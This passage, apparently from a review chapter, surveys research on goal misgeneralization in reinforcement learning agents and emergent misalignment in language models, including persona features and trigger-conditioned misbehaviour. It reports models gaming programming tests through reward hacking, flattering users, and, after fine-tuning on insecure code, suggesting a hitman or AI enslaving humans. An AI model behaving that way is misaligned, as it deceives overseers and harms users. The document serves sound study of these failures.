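With two classes, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N from 11.1 to 8.9, so the classes become easier to separate.

The same compression was associated with worse results on new classes. Chou and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of other objects. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes differed greatly on the new ones, and those with lower effective dimension and utility tended to do worse. The researchers suggest that these networks had kept only the few features that distinguish the original ten classes. For example, a network can tell cows from ships by the grass in the background without representing the shape of a cow.

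They then applied the markers to 20 publicly available designs, each released in two versions. Version 2 was always more accurate on ImageNet, the dataset both versions were trained on. The markers favoured one version in 126 comparisons, and that version did better on a new dataset in 92 of them, or 73 percent. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time.

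That contrast makes the markers look better than they are, because they nearly always favoured version 1. In the published results, always choosing version 1 would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 percent. The markers also did badly on two large vision transformers, getting one of nine predictions right for one and four of nine for the other. They didn't help with blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of the original classes, where ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

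Even so, Chou and colleagues took their measurements from the original classes alone, which avoids the circularity problem. The markers predict how well a network's representations will serve for new classes in general, but not which new objects the network will treat like which old ones, or whether it will rely on an object's colour or its shape when the two no longer go together.

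## How a learned goal attaches to the features of its object

An agent that relies on the wrong feature may pursue the wrong thing. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it with *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

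Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

As with the yellow coins, the training didn't show which of two things was worth pursuing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

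### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent can also miss the coin because it plays badly, or because its developers rewarded the wrong thing:

| Failure | Example in the coin game | Competent? | High reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent falls into lava | No | No |
| Wrongly specified reward | Developers want coins but reward reaching the end, and the agent runs to the end | Yes | Yes |
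| Goal misgeneralization | Developers reward coins, but the agent runs past them to the end | Yes | No |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the agent may then also generalize it badly.

To make "competent" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows some rule d without pursuing anything:

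p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(R) × P(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(d) × P(τ | d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the new environment is low and its behavior there is, on average, more probable under a model of systems that pursue goals (p_agent) than under a model of systems that don't (p_device). In a small grid, when a path led to the goal's old location, the probability that it came from an agent with a goal was more than 99.9 percent. For a path that got stuck after the starting point moved, the probability was 7 percent. This calculation is impractical in large environments, and it requires a list of the goals that the agent might have.

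*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a less mathematical definition of the term that applies to any learning system. A system meets the definition if it can do the intended task in the new setting, if necessary after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. It doesn't need an internal representation of that goal. In one example, the language model Gopher read ten arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. When a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The model could add, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

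Developers should respond differently to an incompetent agent than to one with a wrong goal. More skill usually fixes incompetence, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that an agent with a wrong goal may pursue it more effectively if it gets better at planning.

### Training on cases that separate two goals

One remedy is to include training situations where the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A level *distinguishes* the goal of reaching the cheese from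 the goal of reaching the corner if a mouse that heads for the corner can miss the cheese.

Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and that 1 percent of levels distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it scores 0 in those levels. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop with a mouse that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent with the wrong goal can meet the standard for ending training when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average score.

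Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*:

regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the mouse gets more practice on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its average score on any new mix of levels will be within the same amount of the best possible.

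With random sampling, the mouse went to the corner unless about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With every regret-based method, it learned to look for the cheese when only 1 percent of levels had it outside the corner. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough even with random sampling.

In a third game, with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling because it had to estimate the best possible score from experience and estimated it badly. These methods also fail when no levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, unless the adversary can create such levels. They need the reward to be correct in rare situations, which developers are least likely to have considered. Their advantage is that developers don't have to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn.

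### Which feature becomes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that the goal had attached to colour rather than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze and found a more complicated explanation. A computer image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. When agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line, most took the gem. When the line was green, many took the line instead, probably because they had learned to find the goal through the green channel.

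The agents in each comparison differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Yellow, which a person sees as one feature, was two features for these networks, and chance helped determine which one became the goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such choices more systematically. They trained agents to reach objects in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. Each goal was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on one goal and then another. The main analysis covered 108 of the 298 agents. The other 190 trained with a distractor object in some of their mazes.

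Brown and Young then gave each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each pair 100 times. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, so their choices could have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

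Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, but the order varied with the features. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

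### How value spreads from one object to another

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that has ten adjustable numbers, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent. Let x list an object's features, with 1 for each colour or shape it has and 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is

V(x) = x · Sw

where w is the list of adjustable numbers and S is the *saliency matrix*, which sets how strongly training affects each feature. Let g be the features of the training goal. The probability p that the agent reaches the goal, rather than nothing, is

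p = e^V(g) / (1 + e^V(g))

The model simulates training by changing w to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first part of J rewards reaching the goal. The second part, weighted by τ, is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.

The direction of each change in w is the product of three derivatives. The change in J with p is 1 − τV(g), the change in p with V(g) is p(1 − p), and the change in V(g) with w is Sᵀg, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Each step is therefore proportional to

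(1 − τV(g)) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀg

The first two factors are ordinary numbers, so w always moves along Sᵀg. It stops when V(g) = 1/τ. If w started at zero, it has then reached (1/τ) × Sᵀg / |Sᵀg|². Putting this into the formula for value shows what training on g does to any other object:

V(x) = (1/τ) × (x · SSᵀg) / |Sᵀg|²

The training goal has a value of 1/τ, and the rest of the formula gives the fraction of that value that x receives. This is the same inner-product rule as for factual properties, except that some features have more weight than others.

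Suppose the squared weight is 4 for every shape and 1 for every colour, and no feature affects another. After training on a red cross, |Sᵀg|² is 4 + 1 = 5. A black cross has the same shape, so it gets 4/5 = 0.8 of the red cross's value. A red diamond shares only the colour and gets 1/5 = 0.2, while a black diamond gets nothing. The agent will choose the black cross over the red diamond about 65 percent of the time if the red cross's value is 1, and 92 percent of the time if it is 4.

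The same numbers show how an earlier goal interferes with a later one. Suppose the full value is 1 and the agent trains on a red diamond first. Diamond is then worth 0.8 and red 0.2. When training on the red cross begins, the cross already has a value of 0.2 because it is red, so training adds only the missing 0.8, of which four fifths goes to cross and one fifth to red:

| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red |
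|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

As in the experiments, the value of red increases, the value of cross is lower than it would otherwise be, and the value of diamond persists. The red diamond is worth 1.16 and the red cross 1.00. In this example, the agent has fully learned its new goal but still slightly prefers the old one, because nothing in the second stage taught it to avoid diamonds.

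Brown and Young estimated the real saliency matrix from their agents' choices. The squared weights were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and ring, and 3.5 for diamond, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Red outweighs diamond, which explains the agent that preferred red objects. The matrix also includes smaller effects between features. When these are included and w starts at zero, training on a red cross gives a black cross 0.69 of the red cross's value and a red diamond 0.29.

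The 89.7 percent accuracy came from predicting an agent's choices from its other choices. Predicting them from its training history is harder and more useful. On training histories not used to fit it, the model's average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that ignored the first stage of training had an error of 0.207, so early goals matter. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.155. The model also did well on agents with two goals when the researchers had fitted it only to agents with one.

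These are real forecasts, but they rest on the saliency matrix, which describes how earlier agents generalized, rather than on examining a network before training. The matrix may not apply to other types of network, since Brown and Young used only one design, one training method and one kind of maze. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the seed can matter.

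The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't represent an agent that wants red crosses but has no interest in other crosses or other red things. The colours and shapes aren't arranged in a hierarchy, so the experiment can't show whether a goal would spread to an unusual member of the same category, like a penguin among birds, or to a similar outsider, like a bee.

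### Whether shared values require shared concepts

People usually state values in terms of categories rather than colours and shapes. A rule against harming people depends on what counts as harm and who counts as a person. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine therefore has to align its concepts with people's before it can share their values:

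1. People plan with the concepts they use to represent a situation, and these may leave out some of what is possible.
2. The same action can therefore result from different combinations of concepts and values.
3. A machine that is wrong about a person's concepts can infer the wrong values from what the person does.
4. So a machine must align its concepts with people's to align its values with theirs.

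In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The usual method for inferring someone's values from their behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the rewards that would best explain what they did. It normally assumes that the person knows the true effects of every action, T. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards R together with the person's own simplified version of those effects, T̃:

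P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They then use a result from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) to limit how much difference this can make to the machine's performance:

performance gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × largest mismatch between T and T̃

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of each outcome, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and R_max is 1, the formula multiplies the mismatch by 90, so a mismatch of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 1.8.

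This supports the argument less than it seems to. Alice is completely wrong about what happens if she tries the door, so the mismatch is 2 and the formula allows a gap of 180. But with these settings, total reward can only range from −10 to 10, so no gap can exceed 20 and a bound of 180 isn't useful in her case. More importantly, an upper bound guarantees that a small mismatch does little damage, but it doesn't prove that a large one does a lot. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning the gap can be that large in some cases, but this doesn't make shared concepts necessary in every case.

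*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) better supports the third premise. It reports that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

Rane and colleagues also tested their method on simulated people in mazes. The mazes contained blocks with notches that people could pass through, but some of the simulated people treated the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, someone who didn't understand notches reached their preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the method that also inferred the person's concepts got it right. When 100 real people judged the same paths, 70 percent identified the preference correctly in this case, and 98 or 99 percent did so in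 the other three. The instructions had told them that some people might not notice the notches, so the experiment shows that people can take another person's concepts into account, but not how often they do so without being prompted.

The successful method doesn't share the simulated person's concepts. It represents notches and infers that the person doesn't know about them. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that a machine needs an accurate *model* of people's concepts, which is weaker than the fourth step. Alice's problem is also arguably a false belief about a door rather than a missing concept.

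### The same words with different boundaries

The argument is more convincing when a person and a machine use the same word for different sets of things. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They also mention an image classifier that had learned to label images "wolf" when there was snow in the background.

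Suppose a car's training penalises it heavily for hitting a pedestrian, and every pedestrian in training is at a crosswalk. The developers want the car never to hit a person, and it appears to follow that rule perfectly. But if its category of pedestrians includes only people at crosswalks, it may not brake for someone elsewhere. Making the penalty ten times larger wouldn't help, because the car doesn't apply the penalty to that person. The error is in the category the value attaches to, as it was when the agent in CoinRun attached its goal to the end of the level.

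A model can also learn too narrow a category of "harm". An assistant might agree that it should never harm users but count only physical injuries as harm, and then recommend a ruinous investment. Asking it whether harming users is wrong wouldn't reveal the problem, although asking about particular cases might. People don't always share a single category for a model to match, either. They disagree, for example, about whether an embryo is a person.

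One reply is that a machine can learn values from cases without having the same concepts as people. If the developers add enough examples of people crossing outside crosswalks, the car can learn to brake for them too. It might still have two unrelated categories, one for people at crosswalks and one for people elsewhere, and no general category of person. That wouldn't matter as long as it braked for both. Similarly, people often agree that an act is wrong without agreeing on a definition of harm.

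Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, provide a way to judge how far this reply works. Their learner has people's scores for some actions and uses its own measure of similarity to predict the scores of other actions. The method is Kemp and Tenenbaum's calculation with exact scores, but with similarities in place of covariances.

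Suppose people rate stealing sweets and stealing a pen at −3 each, and these two actions have a similarity of 0.5. If the learner, like its teachers, assigns a similarity of 0.7 between stealing a book and each of these actions, it predicts a rating of 0.7 × (−3 − 3) / (1 + 0.5) = −2.8 for stealing a book. If it assigns a similarity of only 0.2, it predicts −0.8, rating stealing a book as a minor offence.

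Both learners reproduce the scores of the judged actions exactly, so testing them on those actions wouldn't reveal the difference. Wynn and colleagues found that the similarities between new and judged actions matter more than the similarities among the judged actions.

In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, agents repeatedly chose among ten actions from a set of 50 and received human judgements as rewards. Agents whose measures of similarity between actions were closer to people's learned faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning and generalized better to new actions. The results held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for learning human values. But they kept each agent's similarity measures fixed, so the experiments don't show what happens when feedback changes a learner's concepts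 as well as its values.

Defenders of concept alignment can point to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method used to train today's language models. People rank a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that such methods, which seem to teach values from cases, work where people and the model already represent the situation in similar ways. It is hard to tell from successes alone whether the cases were enough to teach the values or whether the model also relied on shared categories, since pre-training on human text may already have given it many of the categories that people use.

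A machine can agree with people about every case they have judged while grouping those cases differently, so identical concepts aren't strictly necessary. But nobody can judge every case in advance. If a self-driving car has never encountered a person in a wheelchair, whether it brakes will depend on whether it groups wheelchair users with the people it has learned to brake for.

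## Whether bad behaviour spreads through a learned kind of character

Language models can carry a bad habit into conversations that seem unrelated to the examples they trained on. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The answers consisted only of code, with no comment pointing out the flaw.

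On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers in ordinary conversation, an effect called emergent misalignment. It suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about a husband, and it said that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to judge its answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

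Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three others. The first was trained on secure code and showed no similar misalignment, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. The second was trained to comply with harmful requests. It did so without becoming broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused explicit requests for harm. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. It didn't become broadly misaligned either. This last comparison is the most informative because the answers were the same and only their apparent purpose differed.

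The exact rates are less informative than these contrasts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate for the same answers changes substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score them. It also describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

### Inferring a character from its actions

One explanation is that the model has learned categories of character, and that the insecure code belongs to one of them:

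1. Flaws that nobody asked for are more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful assistant.
2. In pre-training, the model learned how malicious characters behave, including outside programming.
3. Fine-tuning makes the flawed answers more probable partly by making the assistant more like such a character.
4. So the character's other traits appear in unrelated conversations.

A *persona* is a consistent pattern of character and behaviour that a language model can take on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, because predicting text requires predicting what people and fictional characters will say. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns the model into a chatbot, then refines one of these personas, the Assistant. In their view,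 each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

This is the inference in Anderson's formula, from observed properties to a category and from the category to other properties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three personas are possible. A helpful one writes flawed code unasked with a probability of 0.1, and the other two do so with a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule gives these results:

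| Persona | Probability before training | After three flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 11% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 81% |
| Malicious only when writing code | 0.1% | 8% |

If the user asks for flawed code and all three personas are equally likely to supply it, supplying it doesn't change the probability of each persona. This fits the comparison in which the same code was harmless when the user asked for it. Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning to *inoculation prompting*, in which developers change the training prompts so that an undesirable answer counts as following instructions.

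The last row of the table is a counterpart of "grue". A persona that is malicious only in code fits every training example as well as one that is malicious in everything, so more such examples don't change the odds between them, which stay at ten to one. The account therefore works only if the model has already learned that malice in one area usually goes with malice in others.

Other experiments fit the account. Marks and colleagues cite one in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States had 38 states. The old bird names and the old count of states have little in common except that the same sort of person would give both. The insecure-code effect also appears in models without post-training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned such a model and, because it answers everything in code,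 put their questions to it inside a programming task. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, although these were sometimes hard to tell from insecure code.

But appeals to character can become circular, as appeals to similarity can in studies of people. If the model had become careless instead of malicious, one could have said that it had taken on the persona of a bad programmer. Predicting the result has proved harder than explaining it afterwards. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes a survey, held before the experiments, in which AI safety experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

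### Villains inside the model

One way to avoid the circularity is to look for personas inside the model. OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed pre-training text. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and found which features had become more active. To test whether these features affected behaviour, they *steered* the model, adding or subtracting a feature's direction while it generated an answer.

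Of the ten features with the strongest effects on misalignment, the leading one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. This is good evidence for the persona account, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on pre-training text rather than on the bad advice.

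There was more than one bad persona. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated some of these more strongly and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. A forecast that a model will become "misaligned" is too coarse because different bad examples lead to different mixtures of traits.

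Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of health advice or 75 percent of code was bad. But this is early detection and not a forecast, since developers have to fine-tune the model to see the feature rise. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature by comparing models that they already knew were misaligned. In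 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to a forecast. They report that a model's activity on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, without the need to find a persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for persona features in four openly available models to find out where these features come from (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). About a fifth of the features they selected could produce misalignment through steering, while features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning on bad advice.

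They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that worked. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data is not public, so the ranking shows only what kind of text the features respond to, not whether such text created the features.

Vetter and colleagues found that training models again on those documents, which may have taught them what villains are like, wasn't enough to turn the assistant into a villain. When they cleaned up the human-written documents and presented them as answers to prompts, at most 4.6 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the settings that produced the most misalignment also produced many incoherent answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers based on the same documents. Training on these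 raised the rate to 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, with most answers still coherent, compared with 4 percent when the new text was based on random documents.

One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant. A villainous reply to a user is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a villain is evidence about the villain. The result fits this interpretation well, but a language model wrote the replies and not the documents, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

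### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

Soligo and colleagues studied why a model learns to be malicious in general rather than in only one area. According to Intelligibberish, they found that general misalignment achieved a lower training error than misalignment confined to the subject of the training examples, was less sensitive to disturbances, and had a stronger influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

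The inner-product rule suggests one reason. Let the representation of a medical question be (2, 1), where 2 stands for what all the assistant's conversations have in common and 1 stands for medicine. A question about another subject is (2, 0). A model can learn to give bad medical answers, with a score of 1, in at least two ways:

| Solution | Weights | Score on medical questions | Score on other questions | Squared length of weights |
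|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the weights start at zero, training on medical questions leads to the broad solution, because each step moves them along (2, 1). The narrow solution fits the examples equally well but requires a much larger change to the weights. To learn it, the model would need examples of good answers on other subjects, or a penalty for changing its answers on those subjects.

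This calculation works for anything the conversations share, which could be the assistant's persona or the format of a reply. The ease of learning broad misalignment therefore supports the persona account only if the shared part represents a character.

Soligo and colleagues also found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different data, and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) investigated whether such models also share the parts that do the computation. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, by how far each moved the original model towards misalignment.

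Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment:

| Trained on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
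| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions. Some overlap is also to be expected because all three models started as the same small model. The heads account for much less of the misalignment from medical advice than from the other two kinds. Still, all three kinds of bad advice seem to cause misalignment partly through the same heads.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and reports that the behaviour is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained the recovery. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar recovery in GPT-4o after about 120 examples of secure code. Length may not explain their result, but until someone rules it out, a quick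 recovery is weak evidence that a model has switched personas.

### A default persona and its variants

If bad behaviour spreads because the model learns it as part of the assistant's persona, it should spread less when the model learns it while playing someone else. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* using *system prompts*, instructions that come before a conversation and can assign the model a role. They propose that a model has a default persona, which appears when there is no system prompt and also influences every other role. Training in a context close to the default should change the default, so that the behaviour appears everywhere, while training in a distant context should change only the role used in training.

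The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users who propose an answer to a sum, and cheating on programming tests. The goblin behaviour is based on a real case at OpenAI, where rewarding a chatbot for metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona caused it to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. The researchers used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to play a journalist or an angel, which resulted in 120 fine-tuned models.

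For each one, they measured

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

For example, after Llama had learned to mention goblins under the prompt "a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others. The difference, or narrowness, was only 9.6 points, so the habit had largely spread to other prompts.

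Before any fine-tuning, the researchers had also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default. They averaged the model's representations over 10,000 web texts, once with the prompt and once without, and calculated

distance = 1 − cos(average with the prompt, average without it)

across a band of middle layers. Distance and narrowness had an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The further a context was from the default persona, the more the behaviour stayed in that context.

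This is one of the best forecasts so far of where a model will generalize a behaviour, because the distance is measured in the model before training. However, the researchers chose which layers of Qwen to use partly by testing models they had already fine-tuned, so the forecast is not entirely independent of training. Some prompts also described one of the behaviours, such as keeping reasoning short, and might have kept that behaviour narrow through inoculation, whatever their distance from the default. Zhao and colleagues use distance to rank contexts, and don't claim that it predicts how far a given behaviour will spread.

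To test whether distance has a causal effect, they first trained the model to answer web texts under one prompt as it would under another, and only then taught it the new behaviour. These are the results for a prompt that made the model a "playful mentor":

| Made to answer like | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
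| The default persona | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| An amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| An angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| A competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Moving the mentor to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, and cheating then appeared as often under other prompts as under the mentor's own. This is stronger evidence that distance matters than the correlations are. But the behaviour matters too, since goblins remained mostly confined to the mentor. Among the other roles, the order of the distances also doesn't match the order of the results.

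The researchers also tried to keep behaviours from spreading. They added a penalty to fine-tuning:

loss = error on the training examples + KL(original model ‖ new model), both under the default prompt

The second term, the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. With this penalty, Qwen still cheated on 74 percent of programming tests under its training prompt, but its cheating rate under other prompts fell from 70 to 11 percent.

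These experiments concern one behaviour in many contexts, whereas emergent misalignment is the spread from one bad behaviour to others. Zhao and colleagues studied both together by training Llama on risky financial advice that always followed a particular trigger, such as a code string, and then asking it general questions. When prompts lacked the trigger, 28 to 49 percent of answers were misaligned without the penalty and fewer than 5 percent with it. When the trigger was present, about 60 percent of answers were still misaligned despite the penalty. The penalty largely confined misalignment to prompts with the trigger, but on those prompts the training on bad advice still led to other bad behaviour.

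In reinforcement learning, the penalty did more than confine the behaviour. Qwen trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it supply its own test and pass without solving the problem, a form of *reward hacking*. The table shows the results under the training prompt:

| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
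| With a standard penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0% |
| With the penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Hacking almost disappeared even in the context where the model was trained, which the hierarchy doesn't predict. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and that the penalty made the model less likely to try the loophole. The difference in problems solved between the two penalties is within the variation between runs, but the effect on hacking is clear.

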